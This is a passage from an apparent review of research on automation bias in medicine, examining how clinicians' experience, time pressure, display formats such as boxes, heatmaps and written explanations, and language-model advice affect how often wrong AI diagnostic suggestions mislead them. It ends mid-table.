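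Specialist training and unaided accuracy predicted a lower miss rate. But because the question was yes-or-no, someone who guessed would agree with half of the wrong recommendations. The untrained group's miss rate of 46% was close to that, so they may have trusted the AI too much or been unable to recognise maceration. A hospital would respond differently to these two problems, since warning people about AI errors does little for someone who can't do the task.

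Other evidence on experience is limited and mixed. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice, but cites only two studies for this. Among the ten clinicians in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, those with more years of experience agreed with the AI more often.

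Senior doctors may also reject advice without being good at telling when it is wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images and then saw the AI's answer. When the two differed, professors accepted the AI's answer 66% of the time, senior residents 84% and junior residents 80%. When they rejected it, professors' final diagnosis was right in 11 of 26 cases and senior residents' in 14 of 30. The AI in this study was usually correct, so the professors' extra scepticism often meant keeping a wrong diagnosis.

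### Does experience predict who benefits from AI?

If experience protected radiologists, a hospital could decide who should use an AI tool from their CVs. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tested this idea with 140 radiologists and 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs, with and without the AI's own estimates. Their error was the distance between their estimate and a reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect of AI was

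benefit from AI = unaided error − error with AI

so a negative number means that AI made the radiologist worse. The benefit ranged from −1.3 to 1.4 points, while radiologists' unaided errors averaged between 6 and 14 points.

Years in practice, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict how much radiologists benefited. The researchers also combined the three to predict each radiologist's benefit. The group predicted to benefit more gained 0.07 points and the other group gained 0.09, which is practically the same.

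Unaided accuracy was also a poor predictor. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same X-rays, weaker readers seemed to gain the most from AI. But luck can distort this comparison, as with the most skilled mammogram readers in the study by Povyakalo and colleagues, because radiologists who did badly by chance tend to improve anyway. The pattern largely disappeared when Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's skill on one set of patients and the benefit on another.

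Radiologists who were more accurate without AI were also more accurate with it, but their skill did not predict how much the AI changed their accuracy. Gaube and colleagues found the same pattern in their study.

This study is much larger than most, but it mainly tested how radiologists respond to good advice. The researchers compared assessments made with and without AI. The AI's estimate was within 20 points of the reference for more than 176,000 of these assessments and more than 80 points off for 371. Estimates within 20 points reduced radiologists' errors by 0.7 points on average, while those more than 80 points off increased them by about 17 points. Two radiologists could therefore benefit equally from the tool overall but differ widely in how they handled the rare large errors. The study is good evidence against using years of experience or specialty to choose who gets an AI tool,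 but it doesn't rule out that specialists are better at resisting wrong suggestions.

Reviews of other imaging studies can't settle whether less experienced readers benefit more from AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found several papers in which they did, but many of the studies had only one reader at a given level of experience. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, which covers lung nodules, found only one study that reported senior readers' results separately, and the studies defined "junior" in different ways.

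### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Time might matter as much as skill, because a hurried clinician has less chance to check a suggestion. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues tested this in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) with 28 people who work with tissue samples. Of the 28, 25 were qualified pathologists and 15 had more than 15 years' experience.

Participants estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure before genetic testing because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative result. Each participant judged 20 images alone, then judged them again with AI at least two weeks later. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that the researchers had trained mainly on one kind of breast cancer image. It did well on about half of the study's images and made substantial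 errors on the rest.

To separate automation bias from other errors, the researchers used a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one type of DNA sequencing. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the cut-off as the true value. They counted a case as automation bias only if the AI's estimate was wrong and the participant had been correct before seeing it but wrong afterwards.

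The requirement that the AI be wrong matters because clinicians sometimes abandon a correct answer that the AI supports. In the ear study, 46 correct first diagnoses became incorrect after clinicians saw the AI's answer, but in 33 of them the AI had agreed with the correct first diagnosis. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a condition of the gullet), experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct decision that the AI supported.

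The pathology participants made 560 estimates with AI, and 38 of these (about 7%) met the definition. In another 29, the AI led a participant from the wrong side of the cut-off to the right one. AI still made the estimates more accurate on average. The average error fell from 13.6 percentage points without AI to 11.7 with it when there was no countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when there was one.

The 7% is lower than the miss rate because the 560 estimates include many in which this kind of error couldn't happen, either because the AI was right or because the participant had already been wrong. If the error had been possible in only, say, 140 of them, the miss rate would be 38 out of 140, or 27%.

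The cut-off also makes the count a little arbitrary, because a participant who moves from 26% to 24% can count as showing automation bias, while one who moves from 70% to 30% can't. Some of the small moves might have happened without AI, since people rarely give the same estimate twice. A second round without AI would have shown how often that happens.

### Did the countdown make things worse?

Of the 38 cases, 19 occurred among the 280 estimates made with the countdown and 19 among the 280 made without it. This doesn't show that time pressure has no effect, because with so few cases the margin of error on the difference is roughly four percentage points either way. The countdown could have raised the rate from 7% to 11% without the experiment detecting it.

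The errors seemed to be larger under time pressure. In the 19 cases with a countdown, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 in the 19 cases without one. But the errors varied widely within each group, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval for it, treating the cases as independent, runs from about −4 to 21 points. A few images on which the AI was badly wrong could also explain the difference. Rosbach and colleagues didn't run a significance test on these cases because there were so few.

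There is better evidence that participants relied more on the AI when they were hurried, because this comparison uses nearly all of the estimates. The researchers measured reliance as

reliance = distance from own estimate to final estimate ÷ (distance from own estimate to final estimate + distance from AI's estimate to final estimate)

Someone who estimates 20% alone, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 40% has a reliance of 20 ÷ (20 + 20) = 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. Participants who move away from the AI's estimate also score above zero on this measure, but a separate analysis that accounts for direction gave a similar result. In that analysis, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

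The researchers use the term "anchoring" for this pull towards the AI's estimate. It can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is often sensible. It becomes harmful when the AI is wrong, and participants still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, although less strongly.

More experienced participants relied less on the AI. The model predicts that reliance is about 0.18 lower for someone with over 15 years' experience than for someone with under five. Only two participants had under five years, and the measure includes reliance on good advice as well as bad, so this is weak evidence that experience protects against errors in particular.

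### Few experiments vary the time

Very few researchers have varied the time pressure on clinicians who are using AI, as the pathology experiment did. More often, all participants get the same limit. For example, *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* gave doctors two minutes per case whether or not they had AI. Using the same limit for everyone may make the experiment more realistic, but it can't show how the limit affected the doctors.

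In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 trauma clinicians to decide under time pressure whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases an AI recommendation appeared after the description of the patient, and a quarter of these recommendations were wrong. In 31 of the decisions with a wrong recommendation, clinicians had already chosen the right answer before it appeared, and they switched to the wrong one in only two. In another 12, they answered only after seeing the recommendation, and six of those answers were wrong. Answering first may have protected them, though the decisions they had not yet made were probably harder.

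Time pressure also causes errors without AI. In *The PERFORM Study*, trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 73.2% of questions correctly with unlimited time and 49.6% under a time limit. An experiment that gives wrong AI suggestions to hurried and unhurried clinicians therefore also needs to test clinicians without AI under both conditions. Otherwise, researchers could blame the AI for mistakes caused by rushing.

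Studies outside medicine suggest that the effect of time depends on when the AI's answer appears. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people relied more on automation when they were short of time. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two other experiments with people who weren't experts. In one, participants saw the AI's prediction at the start, and with more time they moved further away from wrong predictions. In the other, they made their own decision first, and with more time they were more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation. In both, people in a hurry tended to stick with whichever answer came first. If clinicians behave the same way, time pressure is most dangerous when they see the AI's answer from the start.

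A countdown is also an artificial kind of pressure. Pathologists usually hurry because they have many samples to get through, not because each one is timed. In their prescribing experiment, Lyell and colleagues interrupted some of the medical students as they worked, which is closer to the conditions on a busy ward. Neither interruptions nor more complex tasks made the students more likely to follow wrong alerts or to miss dangers that the system hadn't flagged.

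### When checking takes effort

Extra time helps only if the clinician uses it to check, and some suggestions are much harder to check than others. A doctor can compare a recommended drug with a patient's list of allergies in seconds. To find out whether an AI scribe left an allergy out of a note, the doctor may have to remember the conversation or listen to it again. Liu and colleagues, citing a 2017 review, report that people defer to automation more as its output becomes harder to verify. A complicated task doesn't necessarily produce output that is hard to verify, which may be why task complexity made no difference in the prescribing experiment.

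The chest X-ray experiment gives some support for this. Wrong advice did the most damage when the disease was in a known blind spot, behind the heart or at the very top of the lungs. Doctors had a viewer that let them zoom in and adjust the contrast, but they had to open it separately and know where to look. Gaube and colleagues conclude that wrong advice was more convincing when spotting the error took extra steps. But they didn't vary the effort directly, and these abnormalities are also easy to miss without any advice.

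The effort of checking may also explain why removing the countdown made so little difference to the pathologists. Counting tumour cells is the reliable way to check an estimate, but it takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate by eye even when nobody is timing them. A few more seconds of looking may not reveal that the AI is wrong.

Physicians can do better when they are able to reason about the advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 critical care physicians to choose a combination of fluids and drugs to support blood pressure in difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case. Those who saw a single AI recommendation chose one of the best treatments 56.3% of the time, but would have done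 so only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the AI. Physicians without AI chose one of the best treatments 47.1% of the time, and the difference between these two groups could be due to chance.

These physicians chose the exact treatment that the AI recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when they couldn't see the recommendation, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. But when the advice was poor, many chose a similar treatment instead, such as the same drug dose with a different amount of fluid, and these adjusted plans were often among the best. Treatment decisions allow this kind of partial correction, whereas a radiologist deciding whether to recall a woman for more tests must choose yes or no.

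## Does the way a suggestion is displayed change how often it misleads?

The same AI answer can be shown to clinicians in several ways. The simplest is a label, such as "abnormal" on a chest X-ray. Software can also draw a box around the suspicious area, or overlay a heatmap with the strongest colours on the parts of the image that contributed most to the answer. Some systems show a similar past case, and others write an explanation. Hospitals also have to decide whether to keep the AI's answer in the patient's record.

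Anything the AI displays beyond a bare label gives the clinician something to check. If the AI reports pneumonia but the box marking its finding surrounds a healthy rib, a radiologist has a good reason to reject the answer. The FDA has asked developers to make their software's reasoning open to this kind of review, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But a box or an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing, and there is experimental evidence for both effects.

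### Boxes and permanent records

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested boxes and record-keeping in one experiment. Six radiologists looked at the same 90 chest X-rays in each of four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked without AI in the first session. In the other three, an experimenter on a video call read out an AI result for each X-ray, and the word "normal" or "abnormal" appeared in the corner of the image.

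The AI didn't exist, and one of the researchers had chosen its results. The researcher gave the correct result for 78 X-rays but labeled four cancers normal and eight healthy X-rays abnormal. The radiologists saw the same results in all three sessions, although they believed they were testing a different program each time. In one session, they were told that the results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the results would not be saved. In the last session, the results stayed on file, and a box outlined the suspicious area whenever the result was "abnormal".

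| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | Healthy patients recommended for CT when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (same X-rays) | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

When the results stayed on file, the bare label raised misses by 30 percentage points and false alarms by 35. The radiologists had found nearly all of these four cancers when they worked alone, so the cancers weren't hard to see. A general change in how readily they ordered scans can't explain the result either, because it would have raised one kind of error and lowered the other.

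The evidence that boxes reduce the harm is much weaker. Bernstein and colleagues excluded one radiologist who had partly seen through the cover story, so each figure for missed cancers comes from only 20 decisions, made by five radiologists on four X-rays. The fall from 33.0% to 20.7% is a difference of two or three decisions. It was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but four X-rays are too few to show whether boxes would help with other cancers.

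It is also odd that boxes helped with these four cancers, because none of them had a box, which appeared only when the AI said "abnormal". Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes saved the radiologists effort on other X-rays, leaving them more attention for the ones the AI called normal. That is possible, but research on CAD suggests the opposite, since readers seemed to treat an unmarked image as reassuring.

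Practice could also explain the improvement. The box session always came last, so the radiologists were seeing every X-ray for the fourth time. The researchers chose this order because a box would have shown the radiologists where to look in any later session. Sessions were almost four months apart on average, so the radiologists were less likely to remember individual images. But before the box session they had used two supposed AI programs that made mistakes, and they may have become warier.

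With a box, false alarms fell only from 86.0% to 80.5%, which could be due to chance. The drop was small even though a box should help most with false alarms, because it shows the radiologist exactly what the AI flagged.

Keeping the AI's answer on record could matter for a different reason. If a radiologist overrules a saved result and turns out to be wrong, a patient's lawyer could use the record as evidence that the software was right. Bernstein and colleagues assume that this makes agreeing with the AI feel safer. The radiologists did raise more false alarms when the results stayed on file (86.0%, compared with 80.5% when they didn't). That difference was statistically significant, but it amounts to only about two decisions out of 40. The radiologists also missed more cancers when the results were kept, but that difference could be due to chance.

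Practice is less of a problem for this comparison because the researchers varied which of the two sessions came first. The size of the effect in a hospital is harder to estimate. Nobody in the experiment could be sued, which probably made the record matter less. But the experimenter also used the spoken results to reinforce the message about whether the AI's answer would be saved, which no one does in a clinic. Deleting the answers would also make disagreements with the AI harder to review. Pesapane advises radiologists to write down each one, because after a year these notes show where the tool fails in their own department.

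### Boxes compared with similar past cases

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues (2024) compared boxes with another kind of visual evidence. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes the experiment, in which 220 physicians (132 radiologists, the rest in internal or emergency medicine) each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant. They looked at each X-ray before seeing the advice, then accepted, edited or rejected it. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong.

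Some physicians saw a box around the area on the X-ray that supposedly led to the AI's diagnosis. Others saw an X-ray that the AI had supposedly judged to be similar, from an earlier patient with the same diagnosis. When the AI's advice was correct, physicians shown a box were right 92.8% of the time and those shown an earlier patient's X-ray were right 85.3% of the time. When the advice was wrong, they were right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively.

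About three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong after wrong advice, so neither display did much to prevent errors. The 2.5-point difference between the displays is well within the margin of error, roughly eight points either way. The experiment can't show whether either display was better or worse than a bare label, because nobody saw one. Nobody diagnosed the X-rays without advice either, so some of the errors might have happened anyway.

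Boxes did make physicians quicker to agree with the AI. The researchers measured "simple trust", which is how far the physician's diagnosis agreed with the AI's, divided by the time spent considering the advice. Simple trust was higher with boxes whether the advice was right or wrong, and the researchers interpret this as reliance without checking.

Reading time may explain part of this difference. A physician can take in a box at a glance but has to compare a past case with the new one, so someone who checks both equally carefully would still score higher with the box. Physicians also spent about as long on wrong advice as on correct advice, roughly 20 seconds with boxes and 23 with past cases. This is more worrying, because they would probably have slowed down if they had noticed that something was wrong.

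### Heatmaps and shifted categories

Heatmaps seemed to help much more in a mammography experiment. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026), had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, first on their own, then with categories suggested by an AI, and finally with both the categories and heatmaps. The researchers had shifted the AI's category by one step for 30% of the mammograms without telling the radiologists.

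When radiologists saw the AI's category before deciding, they followed a wrong one in 65 of 180 decisions (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them, AuntMinnieEurope reports. When they saw the category only after a first reading, they abandoned a correct reading for the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of decisions without heatmaps and 17.2% with them. The researchers call the second error anchoring.

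The table shows how often the two radiologists at each level of experience followed a wrong category that appeared first. The figures for the middle group are calculated from the totals.

| Experience | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 41.7% | 20.0% |
| Medium | 36.7% | about 17% |
| High | 30.0% | about 17% |

Less experienced radiologists followed wrong categories more often and seemed to benefit more from the heatmaps. But each group had only two people, so one unusual reader could account for much of this pattern.

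The fixed order of the sessions could explain part of the overall gain. By the time the heatmaps appeared, the radiologists had already read every mammogram twice, once without the AI and once with it. They may have become better at reading these images, or learned to distrust an AI that was wrong almost a third of the time. If some radiologists had used the plain AI in both of the last two sessions, their results would have shown how much errors fall through practice alone. The sessions were at least a month apart, which limits memory of individual images but not growing distrust of the AI.

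The researchers' statistical model also shows a smaller benefit than the raw figures. After adjustment, the odds of following a wrong category with heatmaps were 0.56 times the odds without them, which would lower the original 36% rate to about 24%, rather than the raw 18%.

These errors may also have been unusually easy to catch with a heatmap. The researchers changed the category the AI had assigned, but a heatmap comes from the AI's own processing of the image. If they left the heatmaps unchanged, a cancer they had moved into a less suspicious category could still have had a bright spot over the tumour. When a real AI system underrates a cancer, the heatmap comes from the same faulty processing and may not reveal the mistake.

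Other experiments with heatmaps found smaller benefits or none. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in the same order. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% with both the answer and a heatmap. The last increase could be due to chance, so neither the heatmap nor the extra practice seems to have made much difference.

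*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* compared radiologists who saw the AI's answer with a heatmap to different radiologists who saw it without one, so the order of sessions could not affect the results. They looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. The average of their sensitivity and specificity was 83.8% with heatmaps and 79.1% without. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain seems to have come entirely from fewer false alarms. Specificity works out to about 77% with heatmaps and 68% without.

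These two experiments measured accuracy over all cases, including those where the AI was right, so they can't confirm or contradict the finding that heatmaps halve the rate at which radiologists follow wrong suggestions.

### Heatmaps that should have exposed the error

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested heatmaps that should have made the AI's errors obvious. In an online survey, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with acute breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each participant assessed two patients without AI and then six with it. For three of the six, the predictions came from a deliberately biased model, such as one that gave anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia.

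About half the participants also saw heatmaps of the chest X-rays. According to the University of Michigan, the biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as older patients' low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to notice this and stop relying on the model.

Heatmaps did not clearly reduce how often the biased models misled participants. Participants were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Predictions from the biased models lowered this by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The 2.2-point difference could be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have had no effect, or they may have prevented more than half of the drop. Without heatmaps, most of the drop was in specificity, meaning participants diagnosed conditions that the patients didn't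 have.

The unbiased model helped slightly, raising accuracy by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. Jabbour's results are more informative about harm than most because the researchers measured participants' accuracy without AI and assigned the heatmaps at random. However, few participants were probably experts at reading X-rays. A radiologist might have been more likely to see that the highlighted areas had nothing to do with pneumonia.

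The small experiment in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* varied the explanations shown with an AI's suggestions for 15 mammograms. Radiologists tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong, whichever explanation they saw.

### Explanations in words

Written explanations are easier to understand than heatmaps, but that may also make them more likely to mislead. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in a study of 85 doctors and medical students who had training in chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and it was wrong 30% of the time. Participants saw 20 X-rays with only the suggestion, 20 with a heatmap added, 20 with a written explanation added and 20 with both. The order of these conditions varied at random.

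Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. When the AI was wrong, though, participants' accuracy with text explanations alone was 6.2 percentage points lower than with heatmaps and 7.3 points lower than with heatmaps and text together.

Participants nevertheless liked text best and heatmaps least. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. A hospital that chose the display its doctors found most useful could therefore end up with the one that misleads them most.

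The form of the text also matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, who all diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked alone. The other three received advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, each in a different form: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

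Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. The gains from seeing a single diagnosis (5.0 points) or a list of diagnoses (2.5 points) could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that seeing the reasoning helps radiologists catch and correct the model's errors.

Their figures for how often radiologists followed the model only partly support this. Where the table gives a range, the rate depended on whether the model's explanation was also correct. For the list, the figures refer to the top diagnosis.

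| Format | Cases the model got right | Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 15 of 20 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 13 of 20 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when the model showed step-by-step reasoning as when it gave a single diagnosis with hardly any explanation. Reasoning seems to protect against following wrong diagnoses only in comparison with the list. It still had an advantage over the single diagnosis, probably because the model was right slightly more often and radiologists were more willing to follow its correct diagnoses.

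The comparison is also uneven, because the model made different mistakes in each format. Step-by-step reasoning still did better when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But its advantage disappeared when they included only cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis. The percentages suggest that only eight cases remained. Radiologists were so accurate that the model was probably right in most of them, so this check provides little evidence about catching errors.

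The list's results are still concerning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. That could explain why they chose from the list, but not why they so often chose the first item. In three of the seven cases where the first item was wrong, the right diagnosis was further down. The wrong first items may have been more plausible than the wrong diagnoses in the other formats. Some radiologists might also have made the same mistakes without any advice.

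### Why the results conflict

The quality of the explanation accounts for some of the disagreement. Kayser and colleagues asked three radiologists to rate how much of each explanation was medically correct. An explanation can score well even when the AI's diagnosis is wrong, for instance if it correctly describes a cloudy area in the lung but names the wrong cause.

Good explanations made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Poor explanations helped participants recognize and reject wrong suggestions, as in one case where the AI wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung. In another case, convincing explanations led participants to agree when the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs. Participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong suggestion with a relatively good written explanation than with no explanation.

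This fits several other results. In the experiment by Prinster and colleagues, three radiologists prepared the boxes and chose the past cases to resemble the output of a good AI system, so wrong advice came with plausible evidence, and most physicians accepted the advice. In the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, a heatmap may have contradicted the shifted category beside it, which would have helped the radiologists catch the error. Better AI could make the problem worse, because a model that describes images well will probably still describe them well when its diagnosis is wrong.

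Jabbour's heatmaps were poor and should have exposed the error, so the quality of the explanation doesn't account for the result. A poor explanation helps only if the clinician examines it and recognises what is wrong. Kayser's participants had training in chest X-rays, and after every case they had to rate how useful the explanation had been for deciding whether the AI was right, which probably made them look harder. Jabbour's participants needed to understand that the colours showed which areas had influenced the model, and then to realise that bone density was a strange reason to diagnose pneumonia. Pesapane warns that a heatmap shows which areas influenced the AI but not why, and that radiologists should treat it as a prompt to look again rather than as reassurance.

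Bernstein and colleagues compared boxes with a bare label, while Prinster and colleagues compared them with a past case, so boxes could be better than a label and still encourage quick agreement. More importantly, the two experiments in which a display most clearly reduced errors, Bernstein's with boxes and Pesapane's with heatmaps, both showed that display last. Jabbour assigned heatmaps at random and found no clear protection. Kayser randomized the order and found that the benefit of heatmaps depended on their quality. The halving of errors in Milan is therefore probably more than heatmaps would achieve in general.

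Most displays offer clinicians little to check when the AI misses something. If it overlooks a tumour, it draws no box around it, and a heatmap may highlight nothing unusual. Boxes therefore give radiologists a way to question false alarms, but no direct help with missed cancers, which are usually more dangerous.

### Why false alarms misled some readers and not others

False alarms clearly misled Bernstein's radiologists, but the Nottingham mammogram readers recalled fewer healthy women when the tool raised false alarms.

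One difference between the displays is how much information they gave readers. Low scores from the Nottingham tool may have reassured readers about suspicious-looking spots, which the word "abnormal" alone can't do. Marking the location seems to matter less, since adding a box barely reduced false alarms among Bernstein's radiologists.

The alarms also differed in how often they were right. Bernstein's AI marked 49 X-rays as abnormal, and 41 of those patients (84%) had cancer. In the Nottingham set, according to Taib and colleagues' case counts, the tool correctly marked 26 cancers and wrongly marked 14 healthy cases, so only 65% of its alarms were right. Nobody told the readers the answers, but experienced readers could have noticed that many of the marks were doubtful.

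The decision that Bernstein's radiologists faced may also have affected how often they were misled. They believed that all the patients were smokers aged 55 to 75, for whom a follow-up scan is easy to justify. They may therefore have readily ordered one when the program's answer was "abnormal", especially if that answer would stay in the file.

The difficulty of the images may also partly explain the contrast. Working alone, the Nottingham readers had already recalled most of the healthy women in question, so the number of wrong recalls could rise only a little but could fall a lot. The readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone by their second session, the only one with AI. Researchers could test whether the display was responsible by showing the same false alarms to some readers as "abnormal" and to others as a score of 35.

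## Do physicians reject wrong diagnostic advice from a language model?

When software marks a spot on a scan, a radiologist can check it by looking at the spot again. A language model produces a diagnosis and a fluent argument for it, and Sánchez points out that checking the argument takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. He is also concerned that fluent language may convey more confidence than the advice deserves, though he found no study that had tested this directly.

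Physicians also have more control over a language model than over radiology software, which often shows its result unasked. A doctor can decide whether and when to consult a language model and what to tell it. This could limit the harm from wrong advice if doctors ignore the model whenever they are sure of the answer. But they presumably ask for help mostly with puzzling cases, in which they are least able to recognise a wrong answer.

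### The trial of flawed GPT-4o advice

Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial from Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, 2026), tested optional advice from GPT-4o. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes for the six written cases and could use ordinary reference sources as well as GPT-4o's advice. For half of the physicians, that advice contained planted errors in three cases.

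*Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's public record, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received.

| Average over all six cases | Error-free advice | Flawed advice | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
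|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

As a rough estimate, physicians with flawed advice chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, compared with 90.5% for the other group. This assumes that the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice and that all six cases were equally hard.

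However, only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. If the flawed advice had no effect on the rest, the 29-point drop in the cases with that advice would mean a drop of roughly 40 points among those who read it.

The reasoning score is a poor measure of how often physicians missed the errors, because of how it awards points. According to the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians listed three possible diagnoses for each case, with the findings for and against each one, then chose the most likely diagnosis and named up to three next steps. If the graders marked each item separately, a case was worth up to 23 points, with only two for the final diagnosis.

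Suppose the invented patient has a torn aorta and the model proposes a heart attack. A physician might list both conditions and weigh the evidence perfectly, but then settle on a heart attack and fail to order the scan that would reveal the tear. The physician might lose one point for a reasonable but wrong diagnosis and two for the missing scan, and would still score 20 out of 23, or 87%, despite a mistake that could kill the patient. The accuracy of the first-choice diagnosis is therefore more useful than the total score.

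### How much of the gap is harm?

Everyone in the trial worked with AI, so the gap includes both the lost help from correct advice and the harm from wrong advice. Two similar trials suggest very different estimates of how much of the gap is due to harm.

In an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, the same group randomly assigned 60 AI-trained physicians in Pakistan to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. Average reasoning scores were 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. But access to GPT-4 made almost no difference in a comparable trial of 50 physicians, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), where the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it.

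The planted errors lowered the reasoning score by about 23 points in the three affected cases, estimated by the same rough method as before. If correct advice raised scores by 27.5 points, as in the earlier Pakistani trial, the loss of that help could account for the whole drop, and physicians might have done no better without the model. If it raised them by only two points, as in the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians given the wrong advice would have scored about 21 points lower than they would have without the model.

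The earlier Pakistani trial is the closer match in setting and training. But physicians who used the model in that trial scored 13 points lower than those given error-free advice in the later one, so the cases or participants probably differed. The later trial is good evidence that physicians miss some of the errors in a model's advice, but it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

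### What the trial shows about training

These physicians still missed some of the model's errors after 20 hours of training, which included practice in judging its output. Every participant had the training, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have missed more. Sánchez also makes this point and describes the finding as a signal that needs further testing.

Training could even have made some physicians easier to mislead, because a course on getting useful answers from a language model may make doctors more willing to consult it and follow its advice, right or wrong. To test this, researchers would have to give flawed and error-free advice to both trained and untrained physicians. The group's later trial of warnings, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, doesn't make this comparison because it also enrolled only AI-trained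 physicians.

### Physicians who answered before seeing the advice

Some researchers have measured the missing baseline by asking physicians for a diagnosis before showing them the model's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues did this with 46 physicians who work in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw the answer from CORA, a language model system that looks up passages in medical guidelines and a textbook before answering. They judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

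Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study's counts also make it possible to calculate accuracy separately for right and wrong advice.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physicians correct alone | Physicians correct after seeing CORA's answer |
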